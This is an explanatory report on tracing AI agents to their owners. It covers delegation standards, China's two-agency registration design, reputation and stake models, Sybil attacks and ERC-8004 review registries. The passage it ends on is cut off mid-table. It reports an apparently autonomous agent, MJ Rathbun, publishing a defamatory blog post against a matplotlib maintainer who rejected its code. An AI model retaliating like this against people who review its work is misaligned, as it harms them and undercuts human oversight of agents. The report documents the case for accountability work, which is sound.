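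In an "on behalf of" flow, the agent exchanges the user's token for another one, so it doesn't have to impersonate the user. Another standard lets a user approve a request on one device while the agent works on another. But according to *AI Identity*, as of April 2026 no widely used kind of token contained a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically, and an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on the subject was at an early stage.

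In November 2026, websites still had no common standard for tracing agents, but the IETF was working on the problem. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the identification of agents came up repeatedly at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco that month. It was discussed in the working group responsible for OAuth and in one on identities for software that runs across several systems. The meeting also had a separate session on "Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability", or AUDIT. This was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which IETF participants often use to find out whether a subject deserves a working group.

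Flanagan also points out that much of the discussion wasn't new, because the standards community has dealt with delegation and accountability for decades. Agents make the unsolved problems more urgent, since they act faster and in larger numbers.

### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, and he couldn't find out whose agent it was. According to Willison (2026), an account called "crabby-rathbun" on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected the code, which was clearly AI-generated, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

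Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, and that this task was meant for beginners who wanted to learn how to contribute. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog.

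The link from action to agent was fairly strong in this case because the proposal, the comments and the blog post all came from the same GitHub account, whose history was public. The third part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* uses that history to reconstruct what the agent did. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack, of about 1,100 words, eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

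But nothing linked the agent to a person. Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs, and suggested that the owner could prove it by sending Shambaugh a secret code in a private message, then posting the same code on one of the agent's accounts. This simple form of binding would show that the sender controlled the account, although the sender could remain anonymous.

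The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that somebody came forward as the operator in mid-February without giving a name. This was six days after the attack. The fourth part of the story on The Shamblog summarises their account. They had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator mostly sent it messages of a few words, such as "respond how you want". They denied having ordered the attack or having read it before it went online. When the agent told them about the angry reactions, they told it to act more professionally and kept it running.

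The operator also published the agent's personality file, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down. Shambaugh couldn't check whether the file was genuine, and had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the attack without instructions, 20% that the operator had directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The difference matters for sanctions because somebody who orders an attack deserves a harsher penalty than somebody who leaves an agent unsupervised, and if a human wrote the post, there was no agent to correct. The operator's logs might have settled the question, but nobody could demand them because the operator was anonymous.

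Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, which was true for a volunteer with no power to demand records, but the police might have got further. GitHub and the model providers probably had email addresses, IP addresses or payment details, which a court could have ordered them to hand over. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. For most victims, a trail that only the police can follow is of little use unless the police are willing to investigate something like an insulting blog post.

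The same story also shows what happens when the people responsible are named. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack using quotes that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It soon withdrew the article and admitted the mistake. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than a thousand readers commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh considers this an example of reputation working as it should. Rathbun's operator had no readers whose trust they needed to regain. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive soon afterwards, but the operator could start another agent the next day without anyone knowing.

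The operator did not want to be identified, so a delegation token would have helped only if GitHub had required one. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this.

### Splitting the link between two agencies

The Chinese system that *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes is meant to make the owner's name available to the authorities but not to platforms, businesses or other agents. One government body knows who the owner is. Another knows which agents the owner has. Suppose the guesthouse owner registers the booking agent as a private individual:

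1. The owner opens an app from the State Information Center, which belongs to China's economic planning agency. The app sends the owner to an identity service at the Ministry of Public Security, which checks the owner's identity, including with a face scan.
2. The ministry confirms to the Center that this is a real person and sends a reference number, but no name. The number is always the same for this person at the Center. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person.
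3. The owner installs the Center's software next to the agent and registers the agent's public key. The Center stores the key together with the reference number and issues a credential, which confirms that a verified person is behind the agent.
4. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to create a new proof for that request. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

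A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address, but has no information about the owner. Companies go through a check against the official business register instead of using the ministry's service. Their identity is mostly public in that register anyway.

Now suppose a deposit disappears. Neither the traveller nor the platform can find out who owns the agent, so the traveller has to go to the authorities, who alone can see both the State Information Center's record and the ministry's. They take the agent's identifier from the proof the platform kept and order the Center to hand over the matching reference number. Then they order the ministry to hand over the name that belongs to this number.

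The split has advantages over a single database. Because the ministry's records contain the names and the Center's contain the agents, someone who breaks into only one set can't match names to agents, and neither can a dishonest employee at either body. The platforms have no names to leak or sell. The authorities have to approach both bodies to trace an agent, so each trace leaves two sets of records.

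However, both bodies belong to the same state, and only rules and procedures keep the halves apart, so no technical barrier would stop an improper request if both bodies complied. Nobody tells the owner about the trace. Each body can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs, so it would be hard to find out how often the authorities had misused the system.

The trace also can't always single out one agent. Sub-agents that use the same installation of the Center's software share one key with the agent that created them, so if one of them steals, the proof identifies only the group. That is enough to sue the owner, since the whole group belongs to the same person, but not to find the faulty sub-agent or give it a record of its own.

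The owner on file may also be the wrong person. A fraudster could use a stolen identity, or pay or force somebody else to pass the face scan. The trace would then work as designed but lead to someone like a student who lent their name for $50. The paper predicts this, because every system of real-name registration so far has led to a black market in verified accounts. Its design makes the fraud cheaper, since each person goes through the identity check only once and a single straw principal can then register any number of agents.

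A fresh check for every agent would make fraud more expensive, but honest people with many agents would have to keep scanning their faces. Punishing straw principals would make people more reluctant to lend their names, though it would do little to prevent fraud that uses coerced or stolen identities. A straw principal can be a useful witness because they may know who paid them. Finding the payer takes ordinary detective work, which the identity system can't do.

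### What China has built and what it has standardised

These details come from people with a stake in the system. Yifan He, the paper's first author, runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The three other authors work for the State Information Center, the network information centre and the organisation that manages data on registered companies. They disclose these ties and discuss the system's weaknesses at length, but outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system.

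The paper predates the launch, so it contains no data on how the system works in practice. The authors had built the system, were testing it internally, and planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of 2026. There doesn't seem to be a public report that it launched. They have promised to publish, as far as government rules allow, how much misuse they observe and how often the authorities trace an owner. They also warn that low numbers would be hard to interpret, because a lack of trace requests could mean that the system has deterred misconduct or that hardly anyone is using it.

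Registration is voluntary under Chinese law. But services can refuse agents that lack the credential, so registration becomes less voluntary as more services do.

The system is separate from the seven standards for AI agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026, that China released in June 2026, although news reports described both as identity cards for AI. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) explains that the standards cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the aim is to cut costs and improve security so that more companies adopt agents. The standards are for guidance, according to *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (新浪网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina. Their release doesn't mean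 that the two-agency system was running or that anyone had to use it.

### Who gets to see the link

Designs for tracing agents differ most in who can look up the principal. The table compares five options for a traveller cheated by the booking agent.

| Design | Who can find out the owner's name | What the traveller can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Everyone | Look up the owner and sue | Honest owners lose their privacy too |
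| Login provider, as in the scheme by South and colleagues | The provider, and services that receive the owner's details | Ask the platform or the provider | The provider can follow agents from service to service |
| Digital wallet that the owner controls | Anyone the owner chooses to tell | Hope that the owner cooperated beforehand | Dishonest owners can stay silent |
| Two government agencies | Authorities that can compel both | Report the theft | The state can trace anyone |
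| Cryptographic threshold | A minimum number of key holders acting together | Report the theft | Missing key holders can block a justified trace |

In the threshold design, five institutions might each hold one part of a key, and any three could combine their parts to reveal an owner's name. Two couldn't, even if a government ordered them to, because the mathematics prevents it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that this protects better against abuse than the Chinese design, but says a threshold wasn't used because it would have required rebuilding the ministry's login service, which already offered anonymous confirmations. It also argues that the key holders probably wouldn't be independent, because in practice the state would appoint them. That seems a fair point, but getting three reluctant institutions to cooperate would still be harder than getting two.

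### The case against tracing everybody

All these systems collect information about honest people to catch a few dishonest ones. An agent may shop, write to doctors and look for a new job for its owner. If every request can be traced to the owner, somebody can assemble a detailed picture of the owner's life. Most people can browse in a shop without showing a passport, and they might reasonably expect the same for their agents, but companies that sell identity software for agents often treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement.

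South and colleagues acknowledge that a login provider such as Google could record which services an owner's agents visit and build a profile of the owner. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same owner, or using credentials that the owner stores and shows directly, so that the provider needn't take part each time. With such credentials, the owner could prove that a verified adult is behind the agent without revealing anything else.

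Hiding a user's name doesn't fully protect their privacy. In the Chinese system, an agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so several services could pool their records of what it did. An agent that books one family's dentist appointments will also reveal the family's identity through its requests, however well the system protects their name.

The objection to a state-run system is more serious. In reports from 1997 and 2015, computer scientists including Harold Abelson argued against giving governments special access to encrypted data because it would create an attractive target for attackers, make systems more complicated and set a precedent for other governments. According to the Chinese paper, dividing the data between two agencies deals with the first problem and reduces the second, but the paper doesn't claim to have an answer to the third. It also states the harshest criticism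 of its own design, that it amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface".

They reply that such a system is acceptable only where courts effectively limit what the authorities can do, but they leave open whether this is true of China. The reader therefore still doesn't know whether to trust the system. The technical design can't settle this either, because it determines how many offices the police have to contact, not whether they need a good reason.

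The same condition causes trouble across borders. If a German traveller lost a deposit to an agent from China, German police would need China's help to learn the owner's name. The paper argues that countries with strong courts should refuse requests from countries without them, and predicts that this will split agents into separate markets. A dishonest operator could then choose a country that doesn't cooperate with the victim's country.

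A weaker alternative to identifying the operator is a personhood credential, which shows that a real human is behind an account without revealing who it is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues examined such credentials in 2024, and South and colleagues suggest combining them with delegation tokens. A discussion forum could then admit only agents that act for a verified human. If GitHub had required this, Rathbun's operator could have complied and stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh still couldn't have sued anyone. But a credential that allows only one account per person would make it harder for a banned operator to return, even if GitHub didn't know the operator's name.

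## When does the threat of a bad record deter cheating?

How hard it must be to return under a new name depends on how much a cheat can take and how much the old name would have kept earning. Suppose the booking agent earns its owner $500 in fees every month and holds $5,000 in travellers' deposits at any time (25 deposits of $200). The owner values income a month from now at 95% of income today, partly out of impatience and partly because the business might not last.

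If the owner stays honest, the fees are worth 5 + 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² + … = 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. If the owner has the agent keep the deposits, they get 50 at once but no fee that month, and nobody books under that name again. They then start over under a new name, which earns nothing for n months and full fees from then on. Those later fees are worth 95 × 0.95ⁿ today, so cheating is worth 50 + 95 × 0.95ⁿ.

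Cheating is barely worthwhile if the wait is 12 months, when its value is 101.3, and stops being worthwhile at 13 months, when its value falls to 98.8. So a bad record deters this owner only if a new name takes more than a year to become profitable. The threshold is the same for an owner who plans to steal again each time a new name has recovered.

The required wait depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the agent passed deposits on to landlords more often and never held more than 10, a wait of two months would be enough. If the owner valued next month's income at only 90% of today's, honesty would be worth 50, and even a lifetime ban wouldn't make stealing the worse choice. The wait also depends on how likely a theft is to be recorded. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody records the theft, in which case the old name keeps its customers. Then the wait has to be at least 58 months,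 and if the chance of a record falls below about 47%, no wait is long enough.

Some owners don't have to wait at all. Suppose the owner has already built up a second name with a good record, and travellers who avoid the first name book with the second, which wouldn't have had their business otherwise. Then n is 0, cheating is worth 145, and the bad record doesn't deter it. A stake could, if the owner deposits money in advance and forfeits it after proven misconduct. The stake has to be at least 45 to remove the gain from cheating. An owner who could keep both names fully booked would still lose a lot by ruining one, even without a stake.

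### Paying dues

The waiting period works because travellers avoid new names. But honest newcomers also have new names, and travellers can't tell them from returning cheats. The table shows what each gets. An established honest business is worth 100 in every row.

| Months without income for a new name | Value of stealing and starting again | Value of an honest new business |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145.0 | 100.0 |
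| 6 | 119.8 | 73.5 |
| 12 | 101.3 | 54.0 |
| 13 | 98.8 | 51.3 |
| 24 | 77.7 | 29.2 |

So the shortest wait that deters the cheat costs every honest newcomer almost half of what the business would otherwise be worth.

Travellers also have to be quite strict with new names. If a new name could attract two deposits a month straight away, the owner could steal both every month, using a fresh name each time, and never rebuild a reputation. Those thefts would be worth 76 on top of the original 50, more than honesty would earn however long a full recovery takes. With only one deposit a month, the total would be 88 and the owner would stay honest.

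Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that in a fairly general setting no system can both deter cheats and welcome strangers. In their game, many people meet repeatedly in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Players also occasionally cheat by mistake.

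If names were permanent, players could deter cheating with a simple rule: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round. A cheat would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round, so they would end up worse off unless they were likely to leave before then. If players can change names freely, the rule fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them again. The players could instead threaten to stop all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats. That deters everyone in theory, but in practice the first mistake would end all cooperation.

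A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does work. Veterans cooperate with one another but cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers accept this and become veterans themselves. A player who cheats and then changes names is treated as a newcomer again, so veterans need to cheat newcomers just often enough to make that unattractive. If 5% of players leave after each round, veterans need to cheat newcomers about 54% of the time.

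The group loses a fraction α/(2 − α) of everything the players could have earned, where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. If 5% leave, the loss is 2.6%. A player who stays for the average 20 rounds loses about half a unit out of a possible 20.

By the theorem, no other stable convention does noticeably better, provided the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30% of players leave each round. Newcomers must always be sufficiently worse off than veterans, or veterans would cheat and come back as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for newcomers to lose something that veterans gain. If newcomers start with small deals instead, as the new booking agent does, they lose income that nobody else gets.

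The loss in the game is 2.6%, while an honest booking agent loses half, mainly because the booking agent's owner has more to gain by cheating. A cheat in the game gains one round's normal income. The booking agent's owner, with a spare name, gains 45, or nine months of fees. The more an agent can steal at once compared with what it earns, the worse travellers have to treat newcomers.

Reputation can work even when registration is free, because other people's distrust can put anyone with a new name at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that a costly identity is "formally necessary" for reputation to work, which is right in the sense that a new name has to carry some disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick conclude that quite a lot of cooperation survives with free registration, and they found this distrust of newcomers in real markets. Some eBay sellers waited for a new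 buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of Magic cards expected a newcomer to send their card first.

### Entry fees and unreplaceable names

A platform could also trust newcomers immediately but charge them for each name. In the booking example, a fee of about 47 would deter the cheat. An honest newcomer would lose about as much as before, but somebody else would receive the money.

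Friedman and Resnick considered distributing the fees among existing players, so that the average player gets back what they paid. But people might then stay just to collect the payments, and those who wanted to stay only briefly would lose out. Differences in wealth are another problem. If a rich player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one does, a fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating will keep the poor out.

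They prefer to give each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and issues at most one pseudonym per person for each "arena", such as an auction site. It doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom, thanks to a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope with carbon paper inside:

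1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, puts it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks the real name and makes sure that this person hasn't applied before.
3. It signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
4. The applicant takes out the sheet, which now shows a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

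People can still use ordinary names, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does. Newcomers with a signed pseudonym no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, since they can't cheat and then return under a new one. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation.

The intermediary can't stop people from borrowing somebody else's identity to get a second pseudonym, which is the straw-principal problem again. It is also hard to decide how large an arena each pseudonym should cover. If one pseudonym covers all online auctions, a cheat has more to lose, but a seller of sex toys might not want to sell children's toys under the same name.

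For AI agents, the pseudonym would belong to the person, not the agent. If the guesthouse owner ran 20 agents, they would all have to share one pseudonym, and a theft by one would damage the reputation of the other 19. That should make the owner careful with all of them. But the threat works because the owner can't be replaced, and it requires nothing of the agents.

### Can a system detect many names with one owner?

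So far we have assumed that a new name must earn its record honestly. An owner with many names could instead have them praise one another (a form of Sybil attack), shortening the wait from 13 months to perhaps a few days. Two well-known results show limits on how well a reputation system can prevent this, but both apply more narrowly than people sometimes assume.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers how participants can recognise that several names belong to one party when they know each other only through messages and have no trusted authority to identify anyone. They can test each name directly, or accept a name because names they have already accepted vouch for it.

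A direct way to test whether names belong to different parties is to give each name a task that one party can't do for two names at once, such as solving a hard computing puzzle within a minute. But somebody with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest participant can still pose as a hundred parties. All the names also have to be tested at the same time, or an attacker can pass the tests one after another and collect as many names as they like.

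Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs five participants to vouch for it, for example, then five conspirators can vouch for an unlimited number of invented names, and so can one attacker with enough computing power to pass as five. If participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with a single weak computer can get several names accepted.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless everyone has nearly the same resources and all identities are tested at the same time, which isn't realistic in a large network. An attack that is possible may still not be worthwhile, because requiring a puzzle or a fee for every name makes a thousand names take more computation or money than one. The result also doesn't apply where a central authority exists, even if that authority isn't obvious. For example, Douceur mentions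 systems that identify computers by their internet addresses, and so depend on the organisation that allocates those addresses.

The result also leaves open how an authority would ensure that each person gets only one name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes this gap and says that in practice somebody has to check manually or in person, which may be expensive in a large system.

The second result concerns whether a good formula for reputation scores could make invented names useless, given that people will create them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, represent ratings as a fixed network, where a link from one participant to another stands for trust. They prove that no symmetric formula is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

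A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on who is who. An attacker can build a fake copy of the entire network and take the position of its most trusted member, and the formula cannot distinguish the copy from the original. PageRank, which Google used to rank websites, is symmetric in this sense. Loiseau (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric formulas fail even if the attacker may add only one extra name.

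Formulas that start from a particular participant can better resist fake names. Suppose a traveller's software treats links as pipes and calculates how much trust can flow from the traveller to the booking agent. The agent's owner can add a thousand fake names behind the agent, but this doesn't raise its score, because all the trust must still pass through the few links that honest people have made to it. According to Loiseau, the fake names can still improve the agent's rank. Since its own score doesn't rise, this must happen by lowering the scores of others. PathRank, another formula of this kind, prevents fake names from improving either score or rank.

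Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls full personalisation a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system. The disadvantage is that there is no longer one public score everyone can look up. Travellers who are new to the platform and trust nobody there need help most, but they would learn nothing from a personalised score.

A system can also tolerate Sybil attacks and limit the damage. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) proposes a method that limits fake votes according to the number of trust links honest users have made to attackers, no matter how many names the attackers create. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol in which the worst possible loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of their dealings. However, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022)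 describe a trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks, doing without a central authority, and handling many different kinds of contributions.

Cheng and Friedman's theorem also doesn't account for the cost of fake links. If a platform accepted ratings only after a real payment and kept 10% of it, the owner could still buy the agent a good record, but would lose that 10% on every fake review.

### A model with ratings and stakes

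In the booking example, an agent either has a record or lacks one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) instead describes a record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity measures how much evidence supports them. An agent with five stars from three customers has a high level but low maturity.

The level and the maturity both change gradually. The new level is a weighted average of the old level and the latest feedback, and the maturity rises with the agent's recent activity. Together they determine the volume v, the money that customers entrust to the agent. Volume is zero if either number is zero, and a good rating attracts more volume when a long record supports it.

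In every period, the agent (or whoever controls it) chooses between honesty and cheating:

- Honesty brings in a fee f for each unit of volume, minus the cost of providing good service and the cost of having money tied up in a stake.
- Cheating brings in a share θ of the volume, minus the forfeited stake, which is a share s of the volume, and minus a fixed cost r of starting again.

Now consider only the current period, and ignore the cost of good service. Let a be the cost of tying up one unit of money for one period. Cheating then pays more than honesty if

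(θ − s)v − r > fv − asv.

Solving for s shows that this happens whenever the stake is smaller than

s = (θ − f − r/v) / (1 − a).

For the booking agent, v is 50, θ is 1 because the agent can keep everything, and f is 0.1. If starting again and tying up money cost nothing, the threshold is 0.9, so the stake has to be 90% of the deposits, or 45.

This threshold is the same 45 as for the owner with a spare name, because it leaves out future earnings, and that owner's future earnings are the same whether they cheat or not. If starting again cost 10, a stake of 35 would be enough.

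### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold is higher than necessary for most owners, because they lose future income if they cheat. If a new name earns nothing for six months, cheating is worth 119.8, so a stake of about 20 removes the gain. If it earns nothing for 13 months or more, the owner needs no stake.

In other ways the figure is too low. If serving travellers properly costs the owner 1 a month, honesty pays only 4, and an owner with a spare name has to stake 46. The required stake depends even more on whether thefts can be proved. If the owner forfeits the stake after only half of all thefts, the stake has to be 90, nearly twice the deposits it is supposed to protect.

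In the full model of Gatta and colleagues, which includes future income, a better reputation has two opposing effects, and either can be larger. It gives the owner more to lose, because more customers will come in future, but also more to steal, because more customers have already handed over their money.

In the simplest case, where reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, each extra unit of deposits adds 1 to what the booking agent's owner can steal and 0.1/0.05 = 2 to the value of staying honest. So this owner becomes more trustworthy as the business grows. The effect reverses if the fee is below 5% of deposits, which is 2.5 a month on deposits of 50. With a fee of 4%, an owner holding 50 makes a net gain of 10 by stealing it and disappearing for good, and an owner holding 100 makes a net gain of 20. This suggests that reputation is a poor safeguard for agents that move large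 sums for a small commission, and that the ones with the best records may be the most dangerous.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model on a computer for a wide range of records. In one case, the agent could steal 70% of the volume, earned a fee of 6%, and valued the next period's income at 90% of the current period's. Under their formula, without a stake, agents with less than about 45% of the largest possible volume stay honest because they would steal too little to cover the cost of starting again, while agents above that level cheat. In the simulation, a stake of 30% of the volume was enough to make cheating unprofitable for every agent, and a smaller stake may have been enough. The one-period threshold would have required a stake of about 61%.

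They also compared cheats that keep their old name, with a worse rating, to cheats that have to start again under a new one. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer cases when the cheat had to start again, even though a new name is usually how a cheat escapes a bad record. This is because when a cheat keeps its name, the theft enters the average like any other bad feedback, and most of a good record survives. A platform that handles theft this way, as with the driver who can cheat 62 riders out of 500, gives up much of the deterrence it could have had. But it can't gain much by punishing the old name more harshly than it treats newcomers, because the cheat can always switch to a new name.

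### What stakes cost honest owners

An honest owner gets the stake back but can't use the money in the meantime. If that costs 1% a month, a stake of 45 costs 0.45 a month, or 9% of the monthly fee. At 5% a month, it costs 45% of the fee. The guesthouse owner must also have $4,500 to spare, so stakes can keep out poorer newcomers much as entry fees do.

Gatta and colleagues find that when tying up money is expensive (above 5% a month in the booking example), a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for a well-established agent, because it reduces the income from honesty by more than it reduces the gain from theft. In the slow-changing case, this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as honest business stays profitable. They leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee brings in.

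Stakes can also make honest agents less diligent. If each additional customer requires a larger stake, customers are less profitable, so the owner has less reason to spend money on good service to attract them. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying owners interest on the stake, or accepting assets that owners have little other use for.

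A stake also requires someone to decide whether misconduct took place. Friedman and Resnick mention forfeitable bonds only in a footnote, and note that entry fees have the advantage of needing no such judge. On blockchains, a program can carry out a decision to take away a stake (known as slashing), but it can't detect whether a traveller found somebody else in the apartment.

To prevent stolen deposits, having the platform hold the money is simpler than requiring a stake of 90%. Holding the money would need a similar judge, but the owner wouldn't have to put up $4,500. Stakes make more sense when the platform has nothing to hold, for example if an agent could sell its customers' passport details.

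### What changes when the cheat uses software

Fraudsters used false names long before there were AI agents, but software changes at least three of the quantities in these models.

The first is how quickly an agent can rebuild its record under a new name. A human travel agent can build a record only as fast as they can serve customers, but an AI agent could handle hundreds of small bookings in a day. If travellers judge agents by the number of completed bookings, the 13-month recovery could shrink to a week.

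Travellers could look at the age of the name instead. But then it matters how many names an owner can hold at once, because an owner can register 50 names today and leave them to age at almost no cost. Neither theory deals with this properly, since Friedman and Resnick's game has each player use one name at a time, and Gatta and colleagues leave the use of several names at once to future work.

Software also lowers the cost of entry. The blockchain standard ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent without an identity check. Checking identities would raise the cost, but perhaps not by enough. A cheat might pay a student $50 to register under the student's verified name, but it would take an entry fee of about $4,700 to deter the booking agent's owner.

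All three changes weaken stakes less than they weaken the threat of a bad record. An owner with ten names that each hold 50 in deposits has to put up ten stakes, and rebuilding a reputation quickly or registering a new name cheaply doesn't recover a forfeited stake.

### Who weighs the future?

All these calculations assume that whoever decides whether to cheat cares about future income. That's plausible for an owner who plans the theft, but an outsider who hijacks the booking agent takes the 50 and loses nothing, because the future fees and the stake belong to the owner. An operator who botches an update could also cause a theft without anyone deciding to cheat. The prospect of a bad record can still persuade the owner to invest in security and testing.

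If the language model itself comes up with the idea of skipping reservations, the economic models give no reason to think it would weigh the owner's future fees, because those models assume a concern for the future.

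## What have working reputation registries for agents recorded?

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to read reviews of AI agents on public blockchains, which are databases that many computers maintain together so that no single company decides who may write to them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard behind these reviews, *ERC-8004*, to help agents assess strangers from other organisations. The standard comes close to the worst case in the theory because a new name costs almost nothing and nobody checks who is behind it.

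### What the standard stores

ERC-8004 has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file in which its owner describes the agent and lists the services it offers. The number is a token that the owner can sell. Since reviews belong to the number, whoever buys it gets the agent's record too.
- The reputation registry holds the reviews. A review consists of a score and up to two labels such as "quality", and can link to a file with more details. Reviewers can withdraw a review, but it stays visible as a withdrawn one, and anybody can post a reply.
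- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, another party could run the same job again and lose a stake if it reported the result wrongly.

The reputation registry's software takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so nobody can post a review under somebody else's wallet address, according to documentation from the blockchain company QuickNode (2026). The software also rejects reviews from the agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. But an owner can open a second wallet in seconds and post a review from there.

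The registry doesn't check whether the reviewer has dealt with the agent, or whether the agent exists. One review on QuickNode's website, *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 80 points with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The review doesn't mention any job the agent did.

Under the earlier draft in Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, an agent that accepted a job was supposed to sign a permission for that customer to review it. The review function in QuickNode's documentation doesn't require one. The permission would have kept strangers from smearing an agent, but it would also have let a dishonest agent refuse to be reviewed. Owners could still have praised their own agents by giving permission to their second wallets. According to the draft, Sybil attacks remain possible.

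### Many registrations, few agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews. The validation registry wasn't yet running on any of the three blockchains.

Most registrations don't seem to belong to a working agent. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The paper relies on the services owners declared and describes no test of whether they responded, though its abstract calls them "live". The share of working agents may therefore be even lower.

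On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and owners had registered almost half of the agents in batches. A single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. There can be honest reasons for this. Some owners reserve a number before their agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their users. Still, the number of registrations, which had passed 550,000 by October 2026, is a poor measure of how many agents are operating.

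The reviews are hard to use even if they are all sincere. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% came without proof of payment or a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made even one payment of the kind that agents commonly use there. Reviewers also measure different things. Some people on Ethereum use the label "review" for scores out of 5, and others use it for scores out of 100. On Base, 732 entries labelled "revenues" contain what look like dollar amounts, averaging 1,640. Of the agents that declared a registration on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, 159 had reviews on both, and their scores on the two chains were practically uncorrelated.

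### The price of a fake review

A fake review costs only the transaction fee. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

One review can ruin an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Whoever calculates the average can prevent this by ignoring scores outside 0 to 100, as QuickNode does on its website.

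Even then, an owner can still buy a better average. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, raising the average to a target t takes

n(t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with ten reviews and an average of 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90, which cost less than three cents on Base. Most agents have so few reviews that the median agent needs only one.

However, there isn't much money to steal yet. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, which is 259 times the price of a fake review. The study doesn't show that any buyer lost money by trusting a fake score.

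The standard includes a warning against using a plain average of all reviews. It relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but according to Xiong and colleagues, these services don't exist yet.

### How many reviewers are really the same person?

Every new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer, then traced the funding back from there. If several reviewers' funding led back to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as likely Sybils and removed all their reviews.

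| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
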